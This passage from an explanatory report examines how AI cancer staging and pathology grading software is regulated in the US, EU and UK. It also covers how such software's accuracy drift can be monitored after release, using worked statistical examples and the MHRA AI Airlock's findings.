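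An FDA official said at a town hall in March that a language model may meet this criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)). Two research projects are working on more transparent staging: *SIFTING* (2026) for lung cancer reports and *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification* (2025) for pathology reports.

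A staging tool could quote the sentences it used and name the rule and edition it applied. This would expose a misread tumour size, but not the missed node in the lung example. The tool would quote the sentence about the tumour and give the correct rule for N0, so its output would look convincing. A better display would show every sentence that mentions lymph nodes, using a word search as well as the model's selection. Even then, a busy doctor might not read them, and the FDA's guidance warns about automation bias.

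### Three uses of the same tool

Intended use matters here too, so the same model could have a different status in each of three uses. It could code cases for a cancer registry, which collects data for statistics and research. It could prepare a draft for a tumour board, the meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Or it could enter a stage in the patient's record automatically. The table applies the criteria to a version that reads only text.

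| Criterion | Registry coding | Draft for a tumour board | Automatic stage in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No analysis of images or signals | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Works from medical information | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Poor fit, since nobody is deciding on treatment | Met if it offers options. FDA leniency likely if it gives one stage | Probably not met |
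| 4. Professional can review the basis | Poor fit, for the same reason | Met if the evidence is clear | Probably not met |
| Likely status | Not a device, but for other reasons | No FDA review | Device |

Registry coding doesn't fit the decision-support exclusion because the tool isn't used to advise anyone about a patient's care. The tool may not be a device at all, since a device is generally intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. eHealth Initiative's *FDA Continues Implementation of 21st Century Cures Health IT Software Provisions* explains that the law also excludes software for the "administrative support of a health care facility", such as billing, though a statewide registry fits that wording less obviously. Both arguments are weaker if the company also promotes the registry stage as a basis for choosing treatment.

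The tumour board draft has the strongest case under the decision-support rules because the specialists normally have time to review it and can check it against the original reports. If the node in the lung example were doubtful, the tool could offer both possible stages, IA3 if the node is clear and IIB if it contains cancer. That would be more useful to the board than a single answer and would fit the third criterion better.

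Software that records a stage automatically is the most likely to count as a medical device. The FDA is more lenient when a professional reviews the software's output, but here the stage enters the record before anyone has checked it. The next doctor may not know that software assigned it. Requiring doctors to click to accept the stage would help the company's legal case, but it would protect patients only if the doctors looked at the evidence before clicking.

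FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* covers separate legal exclusions for some software that serves as patient records or transfers and displays data. Software that copies a stage a doctor has already written, such as "pT1c pN2", from a signed report into a database field could fit one of them. Working out N2 from a description of a lymph node is harder to defend as a transfer, because the software has to interpret the record.

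An unchecked stage can also affect other software. The FDA's examples of software that doesn't meet the definition of a medical device include a program that lists treatment options for heart failure based on its stage. A similar program for cancer could follow the guidelines correctly and still recommend the wrong treatments because a language model had missed a lymph node.

If a tool avoids FDA review, the FDA publishes no decision summary for it, so a hospital would have to ask the company for its results or test the tool on the hospital's own reports.

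### Judging generative AI by "competency"

Companies whose staging tools do count as devices also have no authorised generative AI device to use as a precedent. By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none used generative AI, which produces new text or images, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told it that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The tumour board draft would be a good example.

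On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on how to evaluate such devices. It suggests assessing their "competency" roughly as medicine assesses doctors, because the devices have too many possible inputs and outputs to test every one. The first stage would be benchmarking on standard test sets, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* compares to doctors' board exams. The second would be clinical confirmation, which is closer to supervised practice.

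A staging tool's benchmark might include reports with contradictory conclusions or missing findings, and patients whose stage differs between TNM editions. To confirm the tool's performance clinically, a hospital could run it in the background for several months without showing anyone its answers, then compare them with the stages its tumour board chose. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says the FDA's options include this "shadow deployment", tests on past patients' data and prospective studies.

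The amount of evidence required could depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Software that drafts a stage for a board to discuss would act less independently than software that enters the stage automatically, although the harm from a missed node could be the same.

Some of the lawyers' objections concern the FDA's authority. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc of Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that US states regulate the practice of medicine and their laws don't necessarily exclude devices. If the FDA assesses software as though it were a doctor, a state could decide the software is practising medicine and apply its own restrictions. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* also reports concern about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

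This risk seems greater for the automatic stage than for the draft, which would still leave the decision to the board. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz, a device regulation expert, thinks the proposals for testing before release fit existing processes, but some of those for monitoring afterwards may need new authority.

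She also argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, so the new terms could add confusion. She sees a more serious gap in the paper's failure to explain how companies should set the design requirements from which they derive acceptance criteria. A staging tool could pass an exam with an overall score of 90% and still miss half of the N2 patients. The comparison with doctors doesn't help much, since the FDA would still have to decide which errors count as failing.

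For many staging tools, the first question is whether they are medical devices. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled devices doesn't answer it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA not to apply the framework to software outside the legal definition of a device. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The paper isn't draft guidance, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

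### The same tool in Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union law has no equivalent exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on whether the manufacturer intends it to inform the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients. The software that writes the tumour board draft would therefore probably be a medical device, even if it quoted every report sentence it relied on. If it worked from pathology reports, it could fall into class C of the IVDR, which expressly covers cancer staging, and need a certificate from a notified body. A tool that used only radiology reports would normally come under the separate regulation for other medical devices. The AI Act's high-risk duties could apply in either case once they take effect.

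Whether software is a medical device in the United Kingdom also depends on its intended purpose, so software that drafts a stage and software that assigns one automatically would probably both qualify. A registry tool used only for statistics would probably fall outside device law in both places.

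## Checking accuracy after release: the UK AI Airlock and the record of US devices

A validation study tests one version of a program on images or reports from a particular period, but hospitals may then use that program for years. Meanwhile, a laboratory can buy a new scanner, change its stains or start serving different patients, and specialists can change the rules for grading. Any of these changes can make the program less accurate, even if its code stays the same.

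### How accuracy drifts

Engineers call this kind of decline "drift". The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) attributes it mainly to changes in the input data, the patients and how clinicians work.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of change in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a new scanner makes the pink dye look paler. In concept drift, the right answer changes. For example, specialists agreed in 2014 that all cribriform glands, which have sieve-like holes, should count as Gleason pattern 4. Pathologists had previously graded some of them as pattern 3, and a program trained on those older grades would keep grading those glands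 as pattern 3. Better images wouldn't help, because the program needs new training labels.

Measured accuracy can also fall even if the program performs as well as before on each kind of tumour. Suppose it finds 98% of larger tumours and 80% of tiny ones. If one cancer in ten is tiny, its overall sensitivity is about 96%. If the hospital starts to biopsy men earlier and four cancers in ten are tiny, sensitivity drops to about 91%. The manufacturer has nothing to repair, but the pathologists still need to know that the software now misses a larger share of cancers.

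Some problems exist at release and look like drift only because nobody tested for them. TORTUS, a program that writes clinical notes from recorded consultations, has a safety mechanism that removes invented content. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) reports that the mechanism cut the share of text outside the product's intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated data, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use.

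### The February 2026 workshop

TORTUS was one of seven products in the second phase of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with companies to find out where the current rules are hard to apply to AI. On 20 February 2026, the Airlock held a workshop on AI that examines tissue and other specimens. Patient representatives and participants from industry, the NHS, regulators and universities discussed two cancer products.

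PANProfiler Colorectal, from Panakeia, reads ordinary slides of confirmed bowel cancers to predict whether a tumour has lost its mismatch repair system, which normally corrects errors in copied DNA. Doctors use this result to choose treatment, and laboratories usually get it from extra stains or DNA analysis. Octopath, which is still for research use only, detects and counts features of cells on cancer slides. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* lists the mitotic index, a measure of how many cells are dividing, among its outputs. Neither product assigns a stage or a complete grade, but the number of dividing cells is one component of a breast cancer's grade.

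MHRA's account of the discussion, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, is explicitly not an MHRA policy position. The PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, led the drafting. The views in the document are the delegates' own, so a manufacturer can't cite them as rules.

### Who should choose the metrics?

Delegates agreed that manufacturers should continue to report sensitivity and specificity and could add measures of agreement if they can justify them. They disagreed over whether manufacturers or regulators should choose the measures. A manufacturer knows its product best but has an interest in choosing measures that make the product look good, such as a kappa that includes benign slides.

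PANProfiler's sensitivity depends on whether the calculation includes the cases it leaves unclassified. Panakeia proposed a "test replacement rate", the share of cases in which the software gives a definite answer and could replace a laboratory test. Suppose 100 tumours have lost mismatch repair, and the software gives no definite answer for 40 and correctly identifies 57 of the other 60. Its sensitivity is 95% among the tumours it classified, but it has identified only 57 of the 100. If the laboratory tests the other 40 as usual, those patients come to no harm, but the software saves much less work than a buyer might expect from a sensitivity of 95%. A company could also raise its software's sensitivity by setting it to leave more of the difficult cases unclassified. Buyers therefore need to know both the sensitivity and the test replacement rate.

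The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which covers all seven products, recommends that the MHRA publish guidance with worked examples. It also recommends that manufacturers justify their metrics by the device's design, clinical context and comparator, and explain any departure from traditional metrics. This seems sensible, provided the guidance includes a minimum set of metrics that every company must report. The MHRA says on its website that the programme report, like the workshop report, is not formal guidance.

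### When an update is a significant change

British device rules, like American ones, treat significant changes to a device differently from minor ones. Delegates thought a change would probably be significant if it altered clinical outcomes. Panakeia examined this distinction by comparing versions 1.0 and 1.1 of PANProfiler. Version 1.1 used a cleaner dataset and a better-optimised model, and it performed better. Its intended purpose, clinical claim, decision logic and risk class stayed the same, so the company concluded that the update was a meaningful improvement that didn't change the device's purpose or risk.

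That conclusion is in some tension with the delegates' principle. A diagnostic program can become more accurate only by changing some patients' results, and a different mismatch repair result can change a patient's treatment. Read strictly, the principle would make almost every worthwhile update significant. A more practical test would limit in advance how many results may change and in which direction, as a predetermined change control plan can.

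PANProfiler could not use such a plan under the draft British regulations published in 2026. The regulations allow these plans only for products overseen by an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. PANProfiler is a "general IVD", which falls outside that oversight, so the judgement about an update rests largely with the company. In the European Union, software like this needs a notified body's certificate.

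The technical size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The programme report gives the example of DeepX AI, which is skin cancer software. If the company removed the step in which a clinician confirms the result, the algorithm would stay the same, but the risk to patients could be much greater.

### Who should hold the reference slides?

A shared reference dataset, with slides and agreed answers, would let outsiders compare products and check new versions. Delegates did not want manufacturers to control it and proposed independent organisations instead. They suggested that the UK National External Quality Assessment Service (UK NEQAS) or the National Physical Laboratory could help develop and curate it. The programme report leaves open who would be accountable for the data.

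Even if an independent organisation holds the test slides, a company can learn the answers indirectly by testing many versions. Suppose it submits 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a set of 200 slides. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94% by luck. The company could then launch that version and announce an improvement that doesn't exist. The organisation that holds the slides should limit the number of attempts, publish all the results or regularly replace some of the slides.

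Panakeia's proposed framework for a national dataset includes borderline cases, demographic variety and differences between NHS laboratories. Even a dataset with all of these could not show how a program is currently performing at a particular hospital. The MHRA also distinguishes between national benchmarking, local validation and the real-world data needed for surveillance.

### When the software counts more than the pathologist

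Octopath reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists. Molecular stains suggested a high proportion of its detections were real. If so, a study that treated the pathologists' count as correct would score the software's detections of cells they had missed as errors.

But a more complete count does not automatically make the grade more accurate. Pathologists score a breast cancer from 1 to 3 on each of three features, and a total of 6 or 7 means grade 2, while 8 or 9 means grade 3. With one common microscope field size, 8 to 14 dividing cells in ten fields score 2 points and 15 or more score 3. Suppose a pathologist counts 12 and the other two features add 5 points, for a total of 7. A program that finds 32% more dividing cells would count about 16, which would raise the total to 8 and the grade from 2 to 3.

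Those cut-offs are useful because researchers linked them to the outcomes of patients whose cells a pathologist had counted. A program that counts differently needs its own cut-offs, tested against survival. Delegates said manufacturers could use agreement with humans as a benchmark if they justified it, but considered scientific evidence and data from trials or follow-up critical for software that outperforms people. They noted that such evidence arrives slowly. In the meantime, the software could reasonably show the pathologist both its own count and an estimate of what a person would have counted.

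Octopath's sensitivity was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week, which its developers attributed to changes in the patients. Even if its true sensitivity stayed at 91%, chance alone would produce weekly figures between about 83% and 99% if it read 50 cancers a week. An alarm set at 88% would therefore go off every few weeks even when nothing had changed.

The MHRA recommends that manufacturers justify such thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds. A statistically significant decline may be too small to affect anyone's treatment, while a decline confined to one rare but aggressive cancer could be serious without reaching significance.

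The report also recommends guidance on how to show that human oversight is meaningful and on how it may weaken as users come to trust a product, and it suggests strengthening incident reporting. How much of this will become policy is undecided. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), published in September, is meant to guide the MHRA and the government, which planned to respond separately.

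### Outside checks and manufacturers' duties

In external quality assessment, an independent body compares how different laboratories handle the same kind of test. UK NEQAS runs a scheme for digital pathology, which has found problems with slide preparation, imaging systems and how accurately the digital image reflects the glass slide. Any of these could cause a grading program to give a wrong result, even if the program itself works correctly.

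A scheme like this could also send the same tissue to 30 laboratories, have each one stain, scan and analyse it, and compare the software's grades. If 29 laboratories got Grade Group 2 and one got Grade Group 4, that laboratory would know to examine its stains and scanner. The test would not show whether the software grades each laboratory's own patients accurately. Staff may also take more care with a test slide than with routine biopsies on a busy day.

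The manufacturer has a separate duty to monitor its product. In Great Britain, regulations made in 2024 strengthened these requirements for all medical devices, including IVDs. The MHRA acknowledges that the requirements have a weakness when applied to AI, because they rely on a change in performance showing up as a distinct incident. In a UK consultation on AI regulation, 65% of respondents wanted more done on surveillance after release, according to the trade publication HTN.

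American rules have a similar weakness. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they happened again. Drift rarely produces a reportable event. When a program misses a cancer, the pathologist may find it, so no one is hurt. If the pathologist misses it too, no one knows about the error. Even if it is discovered later, every program misses some cancers, so a single miss doesn't show that the miss rate has risen from, say, 5% to 10%.

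Babic and colleagues examined 943 US incident reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Most concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people used each device, so the counts don't show that these two were the most dangerous. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether a health professional had made the report. In the two reports classified as deaths, the caller or the company considered the death unrelated to the device.

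An investigator could learn very little from such records about whether a grading program failed only on one type of scanner. Reports would need to include the software version, the scanner and the number of cases the laboratory had analysed to be useful.

### How many cancers it takes to notice a fall

A laboratory can look for drift itself by counting. Suppose a program had a sensitivity of 95% when the laboratory introduced it, and the laboratory wants to know if this falls to 90%. It checks the software's results on 170 confirmed cancers and investigates if the software has missed 14 or more. With a miss rate of p, the chance of an alarm is:

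P(14 or more misses) = 1 − Σ C(170, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁷⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 13

C(170, k) is the number of ways to choose k cancers from 170. If sensitivity is still 95%, the laboratory should expect 8 or 9 misses, and the chance of a false alarm is just under 5%. If sensitivity has fallen to 90%, it should expect 17 misses, and the chance of an alarm is about 80%, so about one in five such declines would go unnoticed.

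A laboratory that diagnoses 25 prostate cancers a month would need almost seven months to collect 170. If 5% of cancers are Grade Group 5, collecting 170 of that grade would require about 3,400 cancers and take more than 11 years. Ten similar laboratories could collect 170 cancers of all grades in about three weeks by pooling their results. But if sensitivity were 95% at nine of them and 60% at the tenth, the pooled figure would be 91.5%, and they would need separate results for each site to find the problem.

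Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If the laboratory repeats the test on ten separate batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, even if nothing has changed. To reduce that chance, the laboratory can require stronger evidence before acting or use a control chart designed for continuous monitoring.

A laboratory can overestimate the software's sensitivity because it can only count the cancers that the software or a pathologist found. Suppose there are 200 cancers, the software misses 20, and pathologists find 14 of those. The laboratory knows of 194 cancers and calculates a sensitivity of 180/194, or 93%, when the true figure is 90%. Pathologists who rely more on the software will find fewer of the cancers it misses, which raises the calculated sensitivity further. To correct for this, a second pathologist could re-read a random sample of the slides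 that both the software and the first pathologist called benign.

### What overrides can reveal

Agreement rates and override rates (how often clinicians reject the software's answer) are available much sooner, because nobody has to establish the correct diagnosis. Each laboratory needs its own baseline. In Articulate Pro, pathologists gave a different Grade Group from the software in about 41% of cancers during the second-read phase, so an alarm set at 10% would have been useless there.

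A change in the rate only shows that something needs investigation:

| What the laboratory sees | Possible cause | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides rise on one scanner | Worse images or changed settings | Rescan the same slides on another machine |
| Overrides rise everywhere from one date | New software version or grading rule | Run stored slides through both versions and compare the grades |
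| One pathologist overrides far more often | Personal grading habits | Ask a colleague to grade a sample without seeing either answer |
| Overrides fall and reviews get shorter | Better software or less careful checking | Hide the output in a random sample of cases |

The last pattern is the easiest to misread, because a manager could take it as proof that the software is improving. Airlock participants considered review time and the extent of users' edits as indirect signs of how carefully people check AI output. Neither is conclusive. For example, an experienced pathologist may correctly confirm an obvious Grade Group 5 cancer in seconds.

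### Recalls of AI devices in the United States

In the United States, a recall can mean a correction, such as a software fix, or the removal of a product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This suggests that testing before release missed many of the faults.

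*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. This gap may be partly due to other differences between the devices. For example, products that combined software with hardware were recalled far more often than software alone. After adjusting for such differences, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device with no reported problems was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals around these estimates overlap almost entirely.

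The most often reported type of problem among the 43 recalled products was how people used the device, which affected 12 of them. A laboratory that uses a program differently from how its clearance describes, as Galveston does with Ibex's program, therefore has a particular reason to monitor the results.

Neither study is specifically about cancer, and recalls are a poor measure of drift. Lee and colleagues did not count software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so if a manufacturer quietly fixed a program whose performance was declining, the study would not count a recall. A company that monitors its product closely may also find more faults and issue more recalls than one that doesn't.

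Even a device's original accuracy can be hard to establish. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries for 691 devices. Only 323 gave a sample size, 127 gave the number of study sites, and 31 gave the racial or ethnic make-up of the participants. Without those details, a hospital can't tell whether a disappointing result on its own patients is drift or what the manufacturer would have found in similar patients.

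### Three devices with patient outcomes

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had listed by 5 December 2025, looking for evidence of clinical benefit. They linked 34 to trials registered as prospective on ClinicalTrials.gov, although their table lists four of the 34 as retrospective. Twelve had posted results. Only three had a main outcome that directly concerned patients' health, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute.

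ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) points out that this does not show the other 1,354 devices are unsafe or ineffective. The search probably missed some trials, because it took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages. A trial that began after clearance would not normally appear there, and a study registered only on ISRCTN, where Articulate Pro is registered, would not count. ArteraAI Prostate's validation against metastases and deaths used data from past patients, so it would not count as a prospective trial either, although it is clearly relevant evidence.

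An outcome trial may also be impractical. About 3% of the men in ProtecT died of prostate cancer within 15 years. To have an 80% chance of showing that a detection program reduced this to 2.5%, a trial would need about 17,000 men in each group, followed for 15 years. By then the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software several times. If a cancer already has a good treatment, a study showing that clinicians find more of the dangerous cases is often a reasonable substitute.

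That argument is weaker for prostate cancer than for many other cancers, because finding more Grade Group 1 cancers can lead to surgery that men don't need. Researchers could measure biopsies, treatment choices and incontinence within a few years, and those results would be far more informative than another accuracy figure. The review shows that hospitals can rarely look up public evidence that a product made patients better off, though it does not settle whether AI devices work.

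### The 2026 draft life cycle framework

The forum's draft, dated 7 April 2026, sets out how a manufacturer could plan for these problems from the start. It is neither regulation nor guidance, and national regulators can decide how much of it to adopt. The draft divides a device's life into eight steps:

1. Planning and design
2. Data collection and management
3. Model building and tuning
4. Verification and validation, including clinical evaluation
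5. Deployment
6. Operations and monitoring
7. Real-world performance evaluation
8. Sunsetting, or withdrawal from use

Steps 6 and 7 overlap but have different purposes. Monitoring is continuous and often automatic. A grading program might log every override and alert the manufacturer if the share of rejected images doubles. Real-world evaluation is a planned study that uses those records, for example to find out whether the software's errors have changed patients' treatment.

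The IMDRF draft suggests deciding in advance what limits trigger an investigation, with separate results for important patient groups and hospitals where feasible. The manufacturer should also be able to return to an earlier version of the program. Some problems don't require retraining. If a program turns out to work badly on faded slides, the manufacturer might go back to planning, add a warning to the label and repeat the validation without changing the model.

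Manufacturers remain legally responsible for surveillance, but hospitals hold most of the data. A manufacturer can't calculate an override rate if the hospital's system stores only the final report. Ideally, the manufacturer and the hospital would agree before installation on which records the hospital will share and who will investigate an alarm.

The last step is ending support. The draft advises manufacturers to tell users when and why this will happen, suggest alternatives and keep the necessary data. A man on active surveillance could have his next biopsy after the program that graded his first one is no longer available. If the new program gives a higher grade, his doctor will need to know whether the cancer has changed or the difference comes only from the software. The most direct way to find out is to re-read the original slide.
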